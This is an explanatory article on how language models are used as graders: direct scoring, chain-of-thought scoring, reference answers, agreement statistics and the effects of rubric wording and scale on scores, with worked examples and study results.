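# Prompt styles for LLM scoring: direct scores, step-by-step reasoning and comparison with reference answers

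## How a language model grades, and how its scores are compared with human scores

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can score a piece of text. Someone gives the model the text with instructions for marking it and reads the score in the model's reply. Researchers usually call this "LLM-as-a-judge". The model doing the grading is the judge model, and the full text it receives is the grading prompt, which contains the task, the scoring rules, the answer to be scored and sometimes an answer of known quality for comparison.

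A judge model writes a score the same way it writes any other text. It continues the prompt one small piece at a time, picking each piece according to probabilities computed from everything before it. The wording of the prompt can therefore change the score, and so can any text the model writes before it.

Schools have begun to use such systems. Tushara (2026), in *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays*, reported on Markly, a tool from Singapore's education ministry that helps teachers give feedback on essays. But in England, Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking* restates the exam regulator's position that AI may not be the only means of setting a student's mark. Most grading by language models, though, is done to test other language models. In the usual arrangement, described in *No Free Labels* (2025), a candidate model answers a fixed set of questions and a separate judge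 model scores the answers. Developers also use such scores as rewards in training, to encourage the kind of answer they want. Safety researchers use judge models to look for harmful replies. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), the judges checked, among other things, whether a chatbot validates the delusions of a user who shows signs of psychosis.

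### One question, four grading prompts

A student is asked why ice floats on water and writes "because it is lighter than water". The reference answer, an answer of known quality that can go into the grading prompt, is "water expands on freezing, so ice is less dense". The mark runs from 0 to 4. The student's answer deserves some credit, since "lighter" may be a loose word for "less dense". But it is wrong if taken literally, because an iceberg weighs more than a cup of water, and it leaves out the expansion. One teacher might give it 1 and another 2.

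The form of the grading prompt is its prompt style. In direct scoring the judge model outputs a score with no written reasoning before it:

> Mark this answer from 0 to 4. The question was "Why does ice float on water?" and the student wrote "because it is lighter than water". Reply with the number only.

Chain-of-thought (CoT) scoring changes the last instruction, so that the judge model writes out reasoning first:

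> Mark this answer from 0 to 4. The question was "Why does ice float on water?" and the student wrote "because it is lighter than water". Explain step by step what the answer gets right and what it leaves out. Then give the mark.

A prompt with a reference answer supplies something to compare the student's words with:

> Mark this answer from 0 to 4. The question was "Why does ice float on water?" and the student wrote "because it is lighter than water". An answer worth 4 is "water expands on freezing, so ice is less dense". Compare the two and reply with the number only.

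Pairwise comparison does away with the mark. The judge model gets two answers and outputs which is better:

> Two students answered the question "Why does ice float on water?" A wrote "because it is lighter than water". B wrote "because ice has air in it". Which answer is better? Reply A, B or tie.

A prompt can combine these styles. The template for scoring a single response in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts step-by-step analysis before the score, which makes it CoT scoring, although its heading mentions only "pointwise" scoring. A teacher could also add a rubric, which is a set of written rules for awarding marks, such as two marks for lower density and two for expansion on freezing.

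The names of the set-ups come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), which distinguishes single answer grading, pairwise comparison and reference-guided grading. They wanted an automatic grader for open-ended chatbot replies, because older metrics that count words shared with a reference text do badly on them. They tested their judges on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two anonymous chatbots' replies. The paper uses CoT to reduce mistakes in grading mathematics and reasoning, and does not treat it as a separate set-up.

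### Measures of agreement

Agreement is how closely model scores match human scores, and researchers put a number on it in several ways that can point in different directions. Suppose human graders give five essays 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, and a judge model gives the same essays 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4. Write $h_i$ for the human score of essay $i$, $m_i$ for the model's score and $n$ for the number of essays. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the two:

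$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lvert m_i - h_i \rvert$$

Here it is 1, a quarter of the distance from the bottom of the scale to the top. Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line relates the two sets of scores:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2 \, \sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

The bars mark averages. Since each model score is the human score minus one, $r$ is exactly 1. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores, so it depends only on the order of the essays and is also 1 here.

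Cohen's kappa starts from the share of exact matches, $P_o$, and corrects it for the matches that chance would produce, $P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_k p_k q_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of human scores equal to $k$ and $q_k$ the share of model scores equal to $k$. The five essays have no exact matches and a $P_e$ of 0.2, which gives a kappa of −0.25, worse than chance. Plain kappa counts a miss by one point as heavily as a miss by four. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) weights each miss by the square of its size:

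$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of essays with human score $i$ and model score $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. In the example, the average squared gap is 1, compared with 3.08 when every human score is paired with every model score, so QWK is $1 - 1/3.08 \approx 0.68$.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the part of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the essays themselves:

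$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essays}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essays}} + \sigma^2_{\text{graders}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

That is the "absolute agreement" form, and it comes to 0.72 here. The "consistency" form drops the middle term of the denominator, the one for graders who are steadily harsher or kinder than others, and comes to 1. An ICC without the name of its form is therefore hard to read. (Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, turns up mostly where researchers want to know how repeatable scores are.)

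Finally, pairwise accuracy measures how often the judge model ranks the same answer higher as humans do, counting only pairs in which humans prefer one answer. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) computes it without a pairwise prompt, by checking whether the preferred answer got the higher single score. Among the five essays, humans prefer one essay in nine of the ten possible pairs, and the judge model ranks the same essay higher in all nine.

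It helps to put a second, plainly worthless judge beside the first, one that gives every essay a 4.

| Measure | Judge giving 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 | Judge giving 4 every time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Pearson and Spearman correlation | 1.0 | undefined |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.25 | 0 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.68 | 0 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.72 | 0 |
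| Pairwise accuracy | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 (all ties) |

The worthless judge does better on exact matches and mean absolute error. The other judge's fault is severity, a steady tendency to score lower than human graders (or higher, if the judge is lenient), and adding one point to every score would correct it. No adjustment can fix the worthless judge's scores, because they are all fours and don't distinguish better answers from worse ones. Whether severity matters depends on the use. It doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know which of two chatbots writes better, but it does to a student one point below the pass mark.

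Real marks show the same divergence. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* compared the combined marks of three models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) with the official marks of psychology exam essays at three British universities. The average gap between AI and human marks was 5.2 marks at both Cambridge and Nottingham, yet QWK was 0.61 at Cambridge and 0.42 at Nottingham. All three models also compressed their marks towards the middle, with a spread between 0.47 and 0.82 times that of the human marks. Compressing marks evenly doesn't change their correlation with human marks, because the change is linear, but it distorts the marks of the best and the worst students. Averages can also hide large errors on individual essays. Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026) reports a test of ChatGPT on 50 bioscience essays in which overall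 marks were fairly close to the human ones, but the gap on a single essay reached 40 marks.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all answers earn the same score, because chance agreement is then so high that a few mismatches lower kappa sharply. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a work on extracting the reasoning from court judgments, two sets of ratings for the form of a summary matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) includes a milder case, a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 across the ten studies that reported it. Such figures are hard to compare without knowing how the scores were spread and the unit on which agreement was measured. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across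 25 Models* (2026) found correlations between human and judge ratings of only 0.14 to 0.60 on single text samples, but much better agreement after averaging the ratings for each of the 25 models that wrote the samples.

### The human ceiling

If one teacher gives the ice answer 1 and another gives it 2, no judge model can match both. Such disagreement is common. *Marking consistency metrics* uses Ofqual's exam data to report the probability that a candidate receives the "definitive" grade, the one senior examiners would award. That probability was 0.96 for one mathematics qualification and 0.52 for one in English language and literature. A judge model that agrees with a single English marker half the time may be doing about as well as another marker would.

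Researchers therefore compare a judge model's agreement with humans to the agreement among humans, using the same statistic. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of harmful chatbot behaviour, reports a kappa of 0.71 between judge and annotators, close to the 0.76 among the annotators. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators' scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, so any large gap between their scores and a judge model's would be hard to attribute to inconsistency among the annotators.

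*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) calls human agreement the practical ceiling for an automated scorer, arguing that a judge cannot reasonably agree with raters more than they agree among themselves. This is a sound rule of thumb, but a judge can in principle exceed that ceiling. Suppose each teacher's score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, with errors of the same size for all teachers, and that any two teachers' scores correlate at 0.64. A judge that always gave the true quality would correlate at $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$ with a single teacher, and at about 0.92 with the average of three, because averaging cancels part of the error.

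A judge model can exceed the supposed ceiling of agreement between human raters merely because it is compared with the average of several raters, which is easier to match than a single rater. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the judge model tracked the average of 16 experts better than single experts tracked one another, which is roughly what one would expect of any decent judge given the effect of averaging. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues measured this effect in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026). On one rubric, their judge models correlated at 0.418 with individual human raters and at 0.519 with the average of three. The human raters correlated with one another at 0.474, so the choice of target alone determined whether the judges came out below or above the humans.

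*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) gives a strong version of a common reading of the literature, that in subjective domains well-prompted judges agree with annotators at least as much as annotators agree with each other. In the best-known evidence, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of MT-Bench votes, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. They compared individuals with individuals, so averaging does not distort the comparison. But the 85% excludes ties, and a GPT-4 verdict that flipped when the two answers changed places counted as a tie, which probably removed many of the harder cases. With ties included, GPT-4 still agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other, but the figures fell to 66% and 63%, where random voting would give 33%.

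Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, turned the comparison into a test that a judge model can pass or fail. Three annotators scored each of 1,994 machine-written answers against a reference answer, giving 0, 0.5 or 1, and 54 judge models did the same job. A model first had to correlate at 0.80 or better with the annotators' average, and 36 managed it. Han and colleagues then placed each model in a group with the three annotators, computed kappa for every pair, and expressed the model's distance from the humans in units of the humans' own spread:

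$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{model}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

Here $\kappa_{\text{model}}$ is the model's average kappa with the annotators, and $\mu_{\text{human}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas among the annotators. A model is within the human range if its $z$ is between −1 and 1. Twenty-three models were within the range and four were above it. The other nine, including GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat, had passed on correlation but fell below the human range on kappa, which is good evidence that the two measures are not interchangeable.

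However, three annotators make only three pairs, so $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ is the spread of three numbers, and a small change in any of them would move models into or out of the human range. The four judges above the range had kappas of 0.804 to 0.813, against a human average of 0.801. Han and colleagues call these judges "super-consistent" and leave open whether they are more reliable than people or just miss distinctions that people make. The task was also easy, with a reference answer in every prompt and only three possible scores, so passing this test is little evidence that a model can grade essays well.

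### Agreement among judge models

Human scores cost money, but agreement between judge models can't replace them, because the models may all make the same error. Suppose five judge models all read "lighter than water" as "less dense than water" and give the student 3 marks, while teachers who insist on the idea of density give 1. Averaging the models' scores reduces the errors that each makes separately, but not the two-mark error they share. Disagreement between judges is more informative, because it shows that some of them are wrong. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gave three judge models identical prompts and found an average kappa of 0.118 between them, so they cannot all have been right.

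Mukherjee and colleagues show that this happens in practice. They compared five judge models with three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, and reported three correlations.

| What the rubric covers | Judge with judge | Human with human | Judge with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations (made-up content) | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
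| Task quality (checkable constraints) | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

Mukherjee and colleagues class the first two rubrics as subjective. On these, the judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the level found between people. On task quality it was 88%. The researchers extrapolated from panels of one to five judges to a panel of unlimited size and found that more judges would not have closed the gap on the subjective rubrics. For linguistic acceptability, the correlation with the human reference levelled off at about 0.40, compared with about 0.43 for a held-out human rater. For task quality, two judges were enough to exceed the human rater's correlation. However, the study included only one checkable rubric to contrast with the subjective ones, and the difference between judge-judge and judge-human agreement varied widely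 by language, from 0.227 in Bengali to almost nothing in Telugu.

In the essay marks that OpRaise collected, the three models' marks had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.91 with one another, and every pair of models had a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) above 0.74. The models' combined marks fell in the same degree band as the human mark for 63% of essays at Cambridge and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan.

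## Direct scoring: asking for the number at once

Direct scoring takes the least computation of any way to get a score from a judge model, because the model writes only a number. The model computes a probability for every token (a word, part of a word or a numeral) that could follow the prompt, and the software that runs the model picks one token as the score.

When the prompt ends with "Reply with the number only", nearly all of the probability falls on the numerals of the scale. For the student who wrote that ice is "lighter than water", a judge model might give 0.5 to the numeral 1, 0.4 to the numeral 2 and 0.1 to everything else. The software then picks a token according to a setting called the temperature. At temperature 0, it takes the most probable token, so the student gets 1. At temperature 1, it draws a token at random using the computed probabilities, so the student gets 1 on about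 half of the runs and 2 on most of the others. Someone who sees only the score can't tell that the other mark was nearly as probable.

### The most likely score and the expected score

The most likely score is the one with the highest probability. The expected score is the average of all the scores on the scale, each weighted by its probability. If $p(s)$ is the probability of score $s$, then

$$s_{\text{most likely}} = \arg\max_s \, p(s), \qquad s_{\text{expected}} = \sum_s s \, p(s)$$

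Suppose a judge model scores two answers from 1 to 5, with these probabilities:

| | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 4 | 4.40 |
| Answer B | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.75 |

The expected score for A is 3 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.45 = 4.40. The most likely score is 4 for both answers, although A has a 45% chance of a 5 and B has about a one-in-three chance of a 3. Rounding the expected scores also produces a tie at 4. If the software drew one score for each answer at temperature 1, A would score higher 58% of the time, B would score higher 8% of the time, and they would tie 34% of the time.

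This use of the probabilities goes back to *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to grade machine-written text. The judge model first writes a list of evaluation steps for the task, such as judging whether a summary is coherent. These steps go into the grading prompt, and the score is the probability-weighted average. Because the steps are written for the task and not for each answer, the method is close to direct scoring with a model-written rubric. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* credits the weighting for G-Eval's better correlation with human scores than direct prompting. But G-Eval also adds the written steps, so we can't tell from that comparison how much the weighting contributed.

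Two details of the calculation can spoil an expected score. Some probability may fall on tokens that are not scores, such as the first word of a sentence, and G-Eval's formula therefore divides by the total probability of the score tokens:

$$s_{\text{expected}} = \frac{\sum_s s \, P(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(s')}$$

The formula in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which studies models that turn broadly harmful after narrow training, does not divide by the total probability of the score tokens. GPT-4o rates replies from 0 to 100 for how well they respect human values, and a reply with probability 0.6 on 30 and 0.4 on 40 gets 34. If a tenth of the probability went to tokens that aren't scores and the rest kept its proportions, the formula would give 30.6. Some models also write 10 as two tokens, 1 and 0, so the probability of a first token "1" covers both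 1 and 10, and the calculation has to separate them. A scale that stops at 9 avoids this problem.

Some providers don't reveal the probabilities, but you can still estimate the expected score by running the prompt several times at temperature 1 and averaging the scores. The standard error of this estimate is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the judge's score distribution and $n$ is the number of runs. In the example, $\sigma$ is about 0.6 for both answers. With one run each, the gap of 0.65 between A and B has a standard error of 0.85, which is larger than the gap. With twenty runs each, the standard error falls to 0.19. Averaging doesn't help at temperature 0, because nearly every reply would be a 4.

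### What the expected score gains

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much the choice between the two scores matters. Their judges were GPT-4o and three much smaller open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which was built for grading). Each judge scored replies one at a time from 1 to 9 (pointwise scoring), scored two replies in one prompt (pairwise scoring), and chose the better of two replies (pairwise ranking). For ranking, they used the probabilities of the two verdicts instead of score probabilities. They ran the pairwise prompts with the replies in both orders. Each judge did every task with and without a brief explanation before its judgment.

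Each judge was tested on whether its preferred reply matched the human label. RewardBench supplied 2,985 labelled pairs in four parts (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), and MT-Bench supplied the 1,132 of its 1,814 pairs on which the human votes were unanimous. A correct pick earned one point and a tie half a point, so guessing would score 50%. The expected score beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons, which covered every combination of four judges, three tasks, five test sets and two prompt conditions.

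For pointwise scoring, these are the accuracies on RewardBench as a whole, in per cent:

| Judge model | Most likely score, after reasoning | Most likely score, direct | Expected score, after reasoning | Expected score, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

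Nearly all of the expected score's gain comes from breaking ties. In direct scoring, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs and Llama's on 35%. On those pairs, the expected score earned 72% of the points for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, compared with 50% for a tie. Breaking ties therefore accounts for about 3.7 of GPT-4o's 4.0 percentage points of gain and 6.7 of Llama's 7.1. This makes the expected score most useful for ranking answers of similar quality. The experiment provides no evidence that the expected score is closer to the mark a human would give a single essay. It also can't correct for a harsh judge, whose whole score distribution is too low.

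Rounding removes much of the benefit here too. When Wang and colleagues rounded the expected scores before comparing them, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 85.2% and Llama's from 79.3% to 75.0%. They also tried a "risk-averse" score, which lowers an answer's expected score according to how far its probabilities spread toward lower scores. This raised accuracy by about half a point for both judges on RewardBench and by almost nothing on MT-Bench, which is hardly enough to justify a more complicated score.

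Direct scoring was more accurate than scoring after brief reasoning in 30 of the 40 pointwise and pairwise cases that used the expected score. This is probably because the explanation ties the judge to one line of reasoning, which narrows the spread of its scores. With the explanation, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's pointwise scores on RewardBench fell from 0.103 of the scale to 0.039, or from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the nine-point scale. When almost all the probability is on one number, the expected score adds little to the most likely score. Across the four judges, dropping the explanation raised pointwise accuracy on RewardBench by 6.5 percentage points with the expected score and by only 1.4 with the most likely score.

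GPT-4o contributed little to those averages, however. With the expected score, dropping the explanation raised its result by 0.6 points on RewardBench and lowered it by 0.4 on MT-Bench. The large gains came from three small models, with seven or eight billion parameters. So the result is a good reason to try direct scoring with a small judge, and it suggests that a brief explanation makes little difference for a strong one.

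The small models did need reasoning for pairwise ranking. Without it, Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, far below chance, and Llama fell from 80.0% to 76.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two replies at once requires a more capable judge. Most of the drop disappeared when the prompt asked for a score for each reply instead of only a verdict. Prometheus reached 80.9% that way with no explanation, close to its 81.6% in direct pointwise scoring. Only GPT-4o ranked better without reasoning on RewardBench, at 90.5% against 88.6%, but it did slightly worse without reasoning on MT-Bench.

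### The rubric

A direct prompt gives the judge model no room to work out what the marks mean, so one might expect a more detailed rubric to help. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested this for RAND, an American research organisation. Their simplest method put the task, the scale with a description of each score, and the reply format into a single prompt, largely in the words of the experts who wrote the rubric. They compared it with four more elaborate methods:

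- Metaprompting has a language model rewrite the rubric with a grader persona, concrete rules and examples of edge cases.
- The list-of-items method asks about each required element in a separate prompt, scores it 0 or 1 and adds up the results.
- Criteria decomposition splits the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria, with weights tuned on machine-written examples.
- DSPy, a program for optimising prompts, searches for wording that lowers the error on such examples.

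Five judge models graded material that experts had already graded: 235 school essays from the PERSUADE collection, 596 chatbot replies to harmful requests (HarmBench), 48 answers to biology questions (BioTAQ) and 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA online (TwistDNA). The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the "mini" version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all run at temperature 0.

The headline result is that the single rubric cut normalized error, the mean absolute error as a share of the scale, by 9 to 25 percentage points. That figure is easy to misread as an effect of the prompt. The comparison was with weaker judge models, GPT-4.1 nano on TwistDNA and an early Prometheus model on HarmBench, and those models had the same single rubric. The 9 to 25 points therefore measure the benefit of a better judge. To see what the prompt did, one has to hold the judge fixed and compare the methods. Averaged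 over the five judges, the normalized errors were:

| Material | Single rubric | List of items | Criteria decomposition | Metaprompting | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.129 | – | 0.156 | 0.135 | 0.258 |
| Replies to harmful requests | 0.119 | – | 0.257 | 0.454 | 0.205 |
| Biology answers | 0.168 | 0.146 | – | 0.182 | 0.215 |
| DNA orders | 0.058 | 0.092 | – | 0.117 | 0.190 |

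The plain rubric did best on three of the four sets. The list of items did better on the biology answers, where a question could have up to 22 required elements. It helped Claude 3.5 Haiku most, reducing its error from 0.263 to 0.155, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly worse with the list. Dev and colleagues think that small models have trouble with many criteria in one prompt. The results fit that explanation, but with 48 answers the margins of error are wide.

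Some of the worst figures probably come from broken prompts. On the DNA orders, DSPy gave four of the five judges exactly the same error, 0.188, and their differences from the baseline had identical standard errors. Different models are unlikely to match this closely unless the optimised prompts pushed them all to the same scores. Metaprompting on HarmBench shows a similar pattern, with four judges at 0.436 or 0.437. Dev and colleagues attribute DSPy's failures to overfitting on the machine-written examples. The experiment shows the risk of deploying an automatically rewritten rubric without checking it on human-graded answers. It is weaker evidence that careful additions to a rubric do harm. On the school essays, where nothing seems to have broken, metaprompting and the plain rubric performed about equally well.

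With the plain rubric, GPT-4.1 was also competitive with non-experts. On the essays, its error was 3 percentage points lower than that of three administrative assistants who had completed a training module. On the biology answers, its error was 1.5 points lower than that of three research assistants, a difference that could be due to chance.

### The width of the scale

A judge model given a finer scale to reduce ties may not use the extra numbers. When Wang and colleagues replaced their nine-point scale with one of 99 points, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 20% of RewardBench pairs, up from 17%, while Llama's share of ties fell only from 35% to 24%. The models favoured multiples of five, much as people do. However, ties between GPT-4o's rounded expected scores fell from 16% to 3%. A wide scale also makes the expected score harder to compute, because OpenAI's interface returns only the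 20 most probable tokens and some of the probability lies outside them.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested which scale brings model scores closest to human ones. They took 25 items from each of six benchmarks, which ranged from judging the similarity of two sentences to rating the quality of chatbot replies. Twelve graduate students scored all 150 items once on each of three scales (0–5, 0–10 and 0–100), and six judge models did the same, outputting only a number. Every scale allowed fractions, so raters could give 3.7 out of 5 as well as 74 out of 100, and the scales differed only in range. The researchers measured the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) between the students' average and the models' average.

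| Scale | ICC, humans with models | Normalized error |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.111 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.122 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.115 |

Li, Zhao and colleagues conclude that 0–5 is the best scale overall and 0–10 the worst, but this ranking is less secure than it looks because results vary by task and judge. On sentence similarity, 0–100 did best (0.928, against 0.905 for 0–5), and on MT-Bench, 0–10 did best. Among the individual judges, 0–5 clearly beat 0–100 only for DeepSeek (0.696 against 0.624). Its lead was small for Qwen and negligible for GPT-4o (0.816 against 0.810). The two scales tied for Llama, and 0–100 was slightly or clearly better for Gemini and Mistral.

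The students may also have caused part of the dip at 0–10. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale, while agreement among the six women stayed at about 0.93. The men's agreement with the models fell by 0.088 and the women's by 0.026. If one group of annotators used the 0–10 scale less consistently, the models would look worse on it even if their own scoring was no worse.

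Some of the difference between scales may also be noise. Li, Zhao and colleagues reran Llama and Gemini at four temperatures and describe the agreement as largely insensitive to the setting, but Gemini's ICC on the 0–100 scale ranged from 0.704 to 0.784, and Llama's on the 0–10 scale from 0.694 to 0.753. Both ranges are wider than the 0.048 gap between the best and worst scales in the table. The table averages six models, which should be steadier than any one of them, so the figures aren't fully comparable. Still, the difference of 0.013 between 0–5 and 0–100 is too small to justify redesigning a grading prompt.

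A firmer finding is that scores from different scales are not interchangeable. When the researchers rescaled each judge's scores to 0–1, the three sets agreed closely on sentence similarity and toxicity, with average ICCs around 0.95. On MT-Bench the average was 0.740, and for Mistral it was 0.479. At least for open-ended answers, then, doubling a score out of 5 doesn't give the score the same judge would give out of 10. A comparison of two chatbots should therefore use one scale throughout.

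### The order and labels of the score levels

Rubrics usually number their levels and list them from lowest to highest. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing the order or the labels affects scores. While testing a financial assistant at Ant Group, they had noticed that adding one example of a 4-point reply to the prompt shifted the scores of unrelated replies. Five judge models scored the same replies at temperature 0 with a baseline prompt that listed levels 1 to 5 in ascending order, and with variants that used descending or random order or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. The prompt asked for written feedback before the score, so strictly this was CoT scoring, and the effects could be larger or smaller in direct scoring.

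BiGGen Bench is a set of 2,780 replies with human scores. The judges that did best and worst on its stability measures show the range of effects. The correlations are Spearman correlations with the human scores.

| Version of the rubric | GPT-4o: scores changed | GPT-4o: correlation | Qwen3-8B: scores changed | Qwen3-8B: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1 to 5 | – | 0.567 | – | 0.509 |
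| Descending order | 23.6% | 0.584 | 46.2% | 0.522 |
| Random order | 22.6% | 0.595 | 34.9% | 0.483 |
| Letters | 18.2% | 0.563 | 30.5% | 0.484 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 0.575 | 33.0% | 0.481 |

Reversing the order of the rubric changed almost half of Qwen3-8B's scores but slightly improved their correlation with human scores. About a quarter of GPT-4o's scores changed, by an average of 1.2 points, and its correlation also rose. The share of changed scores is therefore a poor guide to whether a prompt has become better or worse. These changes matter a great deal to someone who gets a 3 under one version and a 4 under another, but less to a researcher who averages thousands of scores, provided that every system is scored with the same rubric.

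The changes also can't all be attributed to the rubric. Even at temperature 0, a judge model may not return identical scores twice, and the experiment didn't rerun the baseline prompt to measure this variation. We therefore don't know how many of the 16.5% to 23.6% of GPT-4o's scores that changed would have changed anyway.

Li, Dou and colleagues recommend deliberately departing from convention by using descending order or letters, but avoiding random order, which they say confuses the judge. Their results only partly support this. On BiGGen Bench, GPT-4o's correlation with human scores was highest with random order and lowest with letters. On FLASK, their other dataset with human scores, random order again helped GPT-4o a little, while Roman numerals lowered Qwen3-8B's correlation from 0.504 to 0.461. The effect of a format seems to depend on the judge and the material, so it is sensible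 to test it on answers that humans have already scored.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) offers an explanation for the effect of order. A judge model using a rubric is in effect answering a multiple-choice question, and models tend to favour options at particular places in a list, though the places differ from model to model. The remedy is to run the prompt with the rubric's levels in several random orders and combine the scores. For most models, a few orders were enough to reduce the error. Agreement with human scores improved mainly for models that had a strong bias to begin with.

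A reference answer can also shift scores, depending on its own score. For every question in BiGGen Bench and FLASK, Li, Dou and colleagues added an answer labelled with a score from 1 to 5. The 5-point answers came with the benchmarks, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote and checked the rest. When the label was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen judges tended to give the reply being judged a similar score, whatever its quality. This effect was weaker with a 5-point reference answer. Adding one changed more of GPT-4o's scores than any change to the rubric did (45.5% on BiGGen Bench), but it also brought the judges' scores closest to the human ones.

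## Reasoning before the score

In CoT scoring, the judge model computes the score from all the text so far, including its own reasoning. If it has written that the student confuses weight with density, for example, a low mark becomes more probable. The software randomly samples the words of the reasoning, as it does the score token, so two runs of the same prompt can produce different reasoning and different scores.

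### Where the uncertainty goes

Write $x$ for the grading prompt, $r$ for the reasoning and $s$ for the score. Under CoT scoring, the probability of a score is an average over every text the judge might write as its reasoning, weighted by how probable that text is:

$$p(s \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(s \mid x, r)$$

Nobody can compute this sum because there are too many possible texts, so a run samples one $r$ and then draws a score from $p(s \mid x, r)$.

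Suppose a student's physics solution, marked from 0 to 4, contains a sign error. In half of the runs, the judge mentions the error in its reasoning and gives 2, and in the other half it doesn't mention the error and gives 4. The average is 3, a mark that no run produces, and the standard deviation is 1. But in each run the judge puts nearly all of the probability on one numeral, so anyone who inspects the token probabilities will think it is certain.

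The law of total variance splits the uncertainty into these two places:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathrm{Var}(s \mid x, r)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_r\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid x, r]\big)$$

The term with the expectation outside is the doubt that remains once the reasoning is on the page, and it shows up in the token probabilities of a single run. The other term is the variation between runs whose reasoning differs, and a single run can't reveal it. For the physics solution the split is 0 and 1. A direct-scoring judge with exactly the same doubt about the solution would look quite different:

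| | Direct scoring | CoT scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities on one run | 0.5 on 2, 0.5 on 4 | nearly 1 on 2, or nearly 1 on 4 |
| Expected score from one run | 3 | 2 or 4 |
| Variance visible in the token probabilities | 1 | 0 |
| Variance of the expected score between runs | 0 | 1 |

Direct scoring gives the expected score of 3 in one run, but CoT scoring requires averaging several runs. The standard error of the average over $n$ runs is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so reducing it to a quarter of a point takes 16 runs. A narrow spread of probabilities after reasoning, like the one Wang and colleagues measured, therefore doesn't prove that the judge has become more reliable.

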